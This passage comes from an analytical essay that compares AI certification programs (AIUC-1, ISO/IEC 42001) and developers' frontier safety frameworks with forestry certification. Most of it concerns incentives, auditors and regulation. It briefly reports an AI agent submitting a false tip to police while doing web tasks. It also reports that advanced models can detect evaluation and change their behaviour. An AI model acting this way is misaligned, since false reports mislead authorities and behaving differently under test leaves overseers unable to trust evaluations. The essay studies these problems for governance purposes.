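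| Check again | Every year, with renewal after three years | Tests every quarter, audit every year |
| Sell related insurance | Not part of the program | AIUC |

AIUC has a commercial interest at almost every step. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this to credit rating agencies, whose ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated paid them. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, saw a similar danger in a planned Danish label, because one organisation, funded by certification fees, would have set the criteria, reviewed the applications and carried out the audits.

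AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict because they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. When the voice company ElevenLabs announced a policy for its agents, it credited unnamed "leading insurers", according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. If other insurers pay most of the claims, careless certification would mainly hurt AIUC's reputation.

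Young certification programs often combine roles in this way, as the FSC and the MSC did when they accredited their own auditors. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace a financial institution's own judgment.

### Civil society and costly change

Both certificates have three of the five features of an NSMD program. They don't use a government's authority, they depend on buyers, and auditors check compliance. They fit less well with the other two features, which are shared governance by a wide range of groups and rules that require more of firms than the market already rewards.

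At ISO, each participating country votes through its national standards body. A campaign group can try to join its country's committee, but ISO reserves no votes for civil society. The British committee on AI includes an official of ICAEW, whose members include auditors. The British standards body, BSI, also sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, so writing rules and auditing are less separate than the table suggests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate the legitimacy of ISO/IEC 42001 as "partial". They compared ten AI governance instruments and found that the people most affected by AI had the least say in them.

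AIUC takes advice from a consortium of corporate security chiefs, which had just over 50 founding members, according to Intercom, and has since grown to more than 250, according to Sensiba. The research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and academics at Stanford also contributed. These advisers are mostly technical experts and representatives of companies that buy AI agents. Suppliers have some influence too, since Intercom, a customer service software company, is both certified and a founding technical contributor. Neither arrangement resembles the FSC's voting chambers.

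ForHumanity, a non-profit, offers a more open alternative. It draws on more than 1,500 contributors to write its audit criteria, according to its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023). But an open drafting process may matter little to a supplier whose customers ask for a different certificate.

A sensible supplier would want to meet most of AIUC-1's requirements anyway, because a customer who loses money through a faulty agent may leave or sue. Some of the measures that would take the most staff time are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and having a person approve sensitive actions. Only two of the 51 requirements, on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are mainly about harm to society. A firm can meet these two by either implementing or documenting safeguards, presumably so that a small supplier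 can point to protections in the model it uses.

ISO/IEC 42001 can also require real work, such as keeping records and training staff, but it doesn't oblige a company to give up a profitable product. Neither AI certificate has an obvious equivalent to the FSC's requirement that members leave some trees standing.

### The case for certification

Suppliers may still spend too little on safeguards that would benefit their customers, because customers can't see those safeguards. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can discover some qualities, such as whether a system treats different groups fairly, only by observing the system many times. They can't discover others, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, without inside information. An auditor can collect the observations and ask for the information.

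Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the related argument that AI is a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which bad products drive out good ones. Suppose a careful agent is worth $100 a month to a customer and a careless one $40, and half the agents on sale are careful. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay about $70. If careful agents cost $80 a month to provide, their suppliers lose money and leave the market. A reliable certificate would let these suppliers charge $100, so they could stay as long as the certificate cost less than $20 a month.

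In this example, the certificate changes what the market rewards even though it requires only what customers already want. That brings AIUC-1 closer to the NSMD definition than its list of requirements suggests. But customers pay only for protection they value themselves, so the argument is much weaker for harms to other people.

Cihon and colleagues also write that certification can fail because firms get certificates without meeting the criteria, or because meeting the criteria doesn't solve the problem. To keep certificates accurate, they recommend repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence. AIUC-1 goes further in this direction than ISO/IEC 42001, since its testers attack the agent itself every quarter. To keep the criteria relevant, they recommend emphasising good governance, which stays useful as technology changes, and updating technical criteria often.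 The advice on governance favours the ISO approach, and the advice on updates favours AIUC's quarterly revisions.

A recent incident shows how hard it is to choose the right tests. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting a form. The police system marked the tip as spam. An auditor reviewing the developer's management might ask whether it had a process for anticipating such mistakes. A test of the agent would catch this mistake only if the tester had thought of a similar one.

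Testing also becomes less reliable as models improve because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, advanced models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. They want certificates to depend partly on evidence of how a system performs after release, including whether it benefits its users. The Digital Trust Council, which published their paper, proposes a certificate of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

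Newer AI certification programs have done better than those of 2021, when the argument for certification was mostly about programs that did not exist yet or had no members. Malta had launched a government certificate for AI systems the previous summer, but no company had applied when Cihon and colleagues reviewed it.

### Who joined first

ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders include AI developers, software companies and consultants. Anthropic was among the first developers of the most capable models to get one, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO*. Salesforce has a certificate for its Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI products, and BSI has certified KPMG Australia, an accounting and consulting firm. Such different companies can hold the same certificate because it concerns how they manage AI. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's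 most capable models are dangerous, which the company addresses in its own frontier safety framework.

The early holders of AIUC-1 certificates mostly sell software to other businesses. They include Intercom, ElevenLabs and UiPath, whose certificate covers three products, according to IT Brief UK. The audit software company Fieldguide followed in May 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). One of the latest, the accounting software company BlackLine, announced its certificate on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

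Several of these companies advertise that they were the first in their line of business to be certified: ElevenLabs in voice AI, Fieldguide in auditing and BlackLine in automated financial operations. This is typical of phase I, when a label is valuable partly because competitors don't have it. The advantage may not last long. On 22 July 2026 Lovable announced that it was the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1 (Gustafsson, 2026). By 27 August its competitor Cursor listed the certificate too, along with ISO/IEC 42001, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies.

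Early members of a certification program usually have little to change, and Cursor fits this pattern fairly well. Moras says in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that passing reflected safeguards the company had built over time. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, so there is little time for major redesign. Suppliers do fix some problems during the process, and *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Intercom's AI agent business, Fin, lists correcting gaps and reducing weaknesses as normal steps. Cursor went through two rounds of tests, and an account of what it changed between them would be better evidence of whether it fits the pattern than the final pass.

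### What buyers and insurers do

Companies and auditors say customers want proof. In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an auditor writes that customers, regulators and investors are beginning to ask for evidence of responsible AI. Lovable says its certificate makes it easier for customers to use the product in sensitive work. According to Fin's guide, certified companies get a badge for their websites and sales material. All these sources sell either certificates or certified products, so they have reason to exaggerate the demand.

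The membership of AIUC's consortium is better evidence of interest, because security chiefs often help decide what their companies buy. But a security chief can advise on a standard and still accept suppliers that don't meet it. A public purchasing policy like Home Depot's, but naming AIUC-1, would be much stronger evidence.

Insurance provides a second reward. ElevenLabs put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. In February, it announced that it was the first company to start using an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 (ElevenLabs, 2026). The policy covers the actions of voice agents used by ElevenLabs' customers. If insurers charged less for better safeguards, suppliers would have a continuing reason to improve them, even when their customers weren't paying attention. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, sums up this idea as "The premium becomes the audit" and reports that AIUC has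 raised $40 million.

The insurance incentive, which forestry programs lacked, could make the certificate more effective. It would not make it more legitimate in Bernstein and Cashore's sense, because a supplier that adds a safeguard to get cheaper insurance is following a logic of consequences. Insurers also have reason to care only about losses they might have to pay for, so the premium will not reflect harm that an agent's mistakes cause to people who never make a claim.

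### Competition among auditors

A certificate helps buyers only if auditors are reasonably strict. In the earlier example, suppose every careful agent gets a certificate but lax auditors also approve half of the careless ones. A third of certified agents are then careless. Buyers who know this will pay about $80, which covers the cost of providing a careful agent but leaves nothing for the audit. Careful suppliers will again lose money, even though most certificates are accurate.

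Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that competition could lower standards in this way. Graeme Auld is the political scientist who studied forest certification with Cashore. One of their concerns is that organisations that train and accredit auditors compete for customers and can attract them with cheaper, quicker courses. Demand for qualified auditors already exceeded supply when they wrote, which made quick courses more attractive. It was also unclear what AI auditors should examine or what result should count as a pass.

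Auditors have a similar problem with their own clients, because the supplier picks the auditor for AIUC-1. The supplier also decides which agent to submit, as Zeltser points out, because the standard doesn't define "agent". Auditors who want repeat business may be tempted to promise a fast and easy process, and such promises have already damaged the reputation of SOC 2 reports. There was the same concern about the MSC's competing certifiers.

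Faveri et al. recommend that governments set minimum requirements for auditors' training and credentials. ISO/IEC 42006 now sets some of these requirements for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors without a law, and AIUC does the same for AIUC-1 auditors. Sensiba, for example, had only provisional accreditation until it completed an audit to AIUC's standards, and it announced full accreditation in November 2026. Neither set of rules covers the rest of the AI assurance market. BSI says that hundreds of British firms sell AI assurance and that many of them also develop AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the British government's plan for improving the quality of this market.

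### More certificates, and some convergence

New standards and certificates continue to appear. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency announced a group on trustworthy AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). Two organisations that audit media companies have started an ethical AI certificate for publishers and advertisers (ABC UK, *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*). *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a collection of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects, and finds that companies don't know which rules to follow or which auditors to hire. Organisations that write new rules can keep things simple by copying existing ones, but this makes the existing rules harder to replace.

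AIUC has mostly connected its rules to existing ones. AIUC-1 draws on ISO/IEC 42001, and companies that already have the ISO certificate can reuse some of that work for AIUC-1. Many auditors offer both. Schellman was the first American auditor accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to Schellman (2026), the first for AIUC-1. BSI also sells AIUC-1 audits.

The clearest sign of convergence came in October 2026, when the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2 reports, launched a joint certification with AIUC. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). AIUC is attaching its certificate to a report that buyers already ask for, much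 as the Gold Standard attached its label to the CDM, although SOC 2, unlike the CDM, is a private program.

In forestry, SFI converged with a rival by imitating it, whereas SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 check different things. A supplier may therefore want all three, and their sponsors and auditors can earn more by cooperating. Campaign groups have played little part. Commercial interest is therefore enough to explain this convergence.

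Some companies use moral language. Anthropic presented its ISO certificate as a sign of its commitment to AI safety, and Salesforce mentioned ethical expectations. These statements may well be sincere, but they are weak evidence of a company's motives. Suppliers' stated reasons for AIUC-1 are mostly about customers' trust and access to sensitive work, which suggests pragmatic support.

AIUC's quarterly updates could eventually provide a better test of whether companies support AIUC-1 only out of self-interest. Cursor says it expects each new evaluation to be more demanding. An update might require something expensive, such as human approval for sensitive actions. If certified companies accepted it even though a cheaper certificate satisfied the same customers and insurers, self-interest would be a harder way to explain their support.

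## Safety frameworks of the leading AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 barely address the dangers that worry people most about the strongest AI models, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The leading developers address those dangers in frontier safety frameworks, published rules for testing their most capable models and responding when one develops a dangerous ability. Each company writes its own framework and mostly judges for itself whether it has complied, so a framework is not an NSMD program and is closer to the corporate codes of conduct that Bernstein and Cashore excluded from their definition. But SFI also began as an industry's own code, and within a few years it had outside auditors and an independent board.

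### From one policy to the Paris Call

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards or stop. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or shape AI laws. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

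A government summit in Seoul that same month widened the group. Sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set a level of risk it would not tolerate. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Not all of them published a framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count only 12 companies that had one by March 2026.

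Governments and companies had also agreed to use the Paris summit to define red lines, meaning risks serious enough to need an international response, but they did not do so. TVC News reports that Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and that the British government refused to sign the declaration because it lacked substance.

Legal requirements came next. The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

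On 9 November 2026, France's president hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but including Sakana AI. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

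| Step | Developers that joined | Notable absences | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company policies, 2023–24 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Most other developers | None required |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek | None required, and each company set its own limits |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta | Supervision by the EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators in most cases |
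| SB 53, 2025 | All large developers, by law | None | Fines, but no compulsory audit |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and others | Google, Meta | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |

### Early members with little to pay yet

The most safety-minded companies seem to have published frameworks first. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. In its July 2025 safety ranking of developers, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. The companies published their frameworks in roughly the same order. The match is partly circular because the quality of a company's framework counts towards its grade.

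The three-phase account also predicts that companies joining in Phase I have little to change. This was true of Anthropic in 2023, but not for the same reason as in forestry. Collins Pine already managed its forests well when it joined the FSC, whereas Anthropic's models were still far from the abilities that would trigger the expensive safeguards. Anthropic could therefore make strict promises long before it had to pay for those safeguards.

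The first large compliance expense came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says the costs were reasonable. In the same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. It argued that these threats came mostly from users getting around a model's safeguards, and that only a few employees would be able to steal the model anyway. That may be right, but a forest owner in a certification program usually can't rewrite a rule in the month it takes effect.

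In phase II, a program has to choose between strict requirements and more members. AI developers' terms have become vaguer in some respects, but wider membership does not explain the change well. The Seoul signers promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not control. The Paris Call contains no such promise and no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. Yet it attracted only about half as many companies as Seoul. The three companies that had moved first weakened their terms most clearly.

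### Promises that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 and said that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

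Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that language in February 2026 and now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it moved protection against theft by the most capable states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

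Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe.

Anthropic's argument works only if one developer's pause makes its rivals dangerous enough to outweigh the risk that the pause removes. Suppose three developers each create 10 units of risk, and one of them pauses, which takes its own contribution to zero. If the other two don't change, the total falls from 30 to 20. If they take over the paused company's customers and researchers, and each now creates 16 units, the total rises to 32. At 14 units each, it would be 28, still lower than before the pause. Nobody has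 measured these effects, and a company that would lose money by pausing has an interest in believing that they are large. Anthropic says that the situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It found that tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might not be able to build some of the later safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause.

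Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered the change a broken promise, and that some stopped giving any weight to developers' safety commitments. Williams and Freund point out that the earlier policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed looser safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people think the pause was binding, but they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise the company would not have kept. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

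The new policy also makes conditional promises in the other direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will do the same, and will delay its own models until it can. It will also delay if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong safety argument. These promises are similar to certification in phase III, where high requirements do not expose members to cheaper rivals. But in phase III an auditor tells each member whether the others comply, whereas Anthropic has to rely on its own best efforts to find out.

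Nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic delayed a release to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, and it may extend the delay in January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic evidently judged that it could wait at least six weeks even without a formal commitment, which makes the argument about rivals look less absolute.

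### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has done the most thorough outside check on any developer so far. It reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, and the exchange led both organizations to revise their texts. In May 2026, it published reviews of a second report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low (METR 2026). In its original review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

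Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 for METR's latest assessment. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

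METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

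METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to reveal that redactions had happened and whether they mattered, and it listed the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check much of METR's reasoning and have to trust its account of what the redacted evidence shows.

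The assessment also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in private Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at the time was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

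METR published its findings on 5 November. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that an earlier version of the prospectus had said only that the company "may imminently meet" it. Anthropic was already close to the reviewer's view, and investors were entitled to know, so the review may not have prompted the change.

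The determination could also affect future reviews. Anthropic promises a full outside review whenever a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. But Anthropic does not think its newly released Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold, so this duty may not have begun. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, and revised it in April and July 2026 because it was hard to turn into a usable test. In certification, the program would write the threshold and an auditor would apply it.

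Outside checks on other developers are less extensive. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks of AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Google and Meta therefore accepted closer inspection than the Paris Call demands, although they did not sign it. They may prefer joining a pilot, which they can leave, to signing a declaration that governments might build on.

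Much of the remaining checking is self-assessment. For example, Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met, almost three months early, a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. It built an automated system to find them and compared the results with those of outsiders it had offered rewards. The test is sensible, but the company set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

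### Who could make the rules

A safety ranking can embarrass a company but can't require it to act. The Future of Life Institute chooses the criteria for its ranking, no developer has agreed to follow them, and a company graded D can still sell its models. The ranking might affect purchasing if large customers refused to deal with companies below a certain grade, much as Home Depot announced a preference for certified wood.

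METR has more of what an authority needs, including expertise and access, and developers take its judgements seriously. But it mainly examines whether a company's claims are sound and doesn't write requirements for the company to meet. It also reviews developers only by invitation, so a developer that disliked one review could decline the next unless it had promised otherwise. Anthropic chooses its reviewers, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must approve the choice. METR says it also provides technical help to the European AI Office. Its judgements would have more force there because a government could act on them.

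Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It expects that this may be done through regulation, but suggests that standards bodies and auditors could enforce high standards by voluntary means in the meantime. This voluntary arrangement would be close to a non-state market-driven (NSMD) program if buyers insisted on it.

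*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) makes a broader case for voluntary standards that companies and other interested groups write together in an open process, calling them a "second-best" solution when ideal governance is out of reach. This model has the shared rule-making that company frameworks lack. It would still need a way to make developers accept requirements that cost them money, because an open process does not create demand for a certificate.

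SB 813, a California bill of 2025, offered a different reward. As introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The newsletter Hyperdimensional defends arrangements of this general kind by pointing out that private governance often works closely with governments, as insurance does. A certifier under SB 813 could have made rules that mattered, but its power would have come from the state. Developers would have joined for a pragmatic reason, to gain legal protection.

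The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, wants to make audits more rigorous. It has proposed levels of assurance that range from short audits to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company. These levels would help buyers, insurers or governments specify how much checking they want, but at least one of these groups would have to request it.

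### Fending off states, pushing them or leading them

*Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), which Graeme Auld wrote with Casovan and other colleagues, describes three pathways by which private AI rules relate to government. Companies and civil society groups may use private rules to *oppose and fend off* the state by showing that no law is needed. They may also use the rules to *engage and push* the state into adopting particular rules, according to a summary by the Responsible AI Institute, where two of the co-authors worked. Or they may *lead and inspire*, changing how people understand the problem before governments have settled on an approach.

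In 2022 they thought that AI ethics standards fitted "engage and push", and that early standards might gain an advantage because later rules would build on them. They also expected demands on government to shift, dramatic events to focus attention, and people in different places to want different rules. They thought this instability would produce more private standards meant to prevent state regulation or guide it.

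Events since then support the prediction about early standards. Anthropic says principles from the voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. All three now call for large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But lawmakers borrowed the format more than the content. California requires a company to have thresholds and follow its own rules, but doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. A common standard may now be harder to reach because each developer has its own legal document to defend.

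Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it can set more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy. A company with a single document might remove its more ambitious goals.

OpenAI has also tried to fend off separate state requirements. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or an agreement with a federal agency, arguing that this would avoid conflicting rules. The proposal would also have let a company answer one government's demands by pointing to a commitment it had made to another. SFI had given American timber companies a similar way to answer demands that they join the FSC.

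Anthropic's recent conduct looks more like a mixture of pushing and leading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps the company has taken towards them. It also proposes that the federal government be able to pause training. A company that wanted to keep the state out would be unlikely to ask for that, though a law that bound everyone would also solve Anthropic's problem with its rivals.

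The pathways help describe what a company is trying to do, but they are hard to test. A company can publish the same framework to fend off regulation or to push for it, so these two pathways differ mainly in the company's motives. It can also push for a law in Brussels while resisting one in Sacramento. Demands have clearly shifted, which was one of the expected sources of instability. Anthropic complains that American policy moved towards competitiveness and economic growth after it published its first framework. California, New York and the EU have each written their own rules, which is the local variation that Auld and colleagues had in mind.

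### A young program, or self-regulation on its way into law

One can read this history as the start of a certification program. A careful company went first, others copied it, and they developed a shared vocabulary of thresholds, safeguards and risk reports. Outside reviewers then began to examine the evidence. In forestry, too, the rules came before strong demand. On this reading, the frameworks are in phase I, and a standards body could later combine them into common requirements with an independent audit.

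AI safety frameworks lack the supply-chain pressure that supported forest certification. Sawmills joined the FSC because retailers might otherwise buy elsewhere. Business customers of AI suppliers have little reason to pay extra for protection against a pandemic that would hurt everyone. Campaigners could change this by targeting large corporate buyers, as they did in forestry, but developers created the frameworks and have not depended on such pressure.

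The other reading, that law is absorbing self-regulation before any certification program forms, fits the sequence of events better. Only 16 months passed between the Seoul commitments and SB 53, whereas forest certification operated under purely private rules for 15 years before the United States banned trade in illegally logged wood. Signers of the Paris Call also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. By signing, the companies among them acknowledged that the right to set the standards belongs to governments.

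Still, the laws mostly cover disclosure, incident reports and whether companies keep their commitments. They leave much room for disagreement about whether a safety argument is convincing, and governments may not have enough experts to settle it. A private verifier could fill that gap, as the Gold Standard filled one in the CDM. It would then resemble a symbiotic program built on a government rule.

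### Looking for moral acceptance

A company that morally accepts a program's authority would be expected to stay when a looser alternative appears. AI developers have no common program to leave, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. They are openly following a logic of consequences, although the consequences they mention include harm to the public as well as lost sales. The early policies had appealed to people partly because the companies seemed willing to hold back regardless of what others did.

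A developer should also obey rulings that hurt it. Anthropic's six-week delay is expensive and may well come from conviction. But the company chose the delay itself and can reverse it, so the delay is some evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes the danger, not of whether it would defer to another body. No developer has yet withheld a profitable model under a voluntary framework because an outside reviewer told it to.

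Finally, a developer that accepts a rule-maker's authority should argue about the rules without rejecting the body that makes them. Anthropic comes closest. It kept giving METR access after METR criticised its February report, and it has asked for third parties to judge every developer's safety arguments, including its own. Both are easier when the reviewer can't block a release. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the EU code, objecting that it went beyond the AI Act. But that objection relies on the Act, which implies some acceptance of the EU's right to legislate. When developers argue in this way, the authority they accept is usually a government's.
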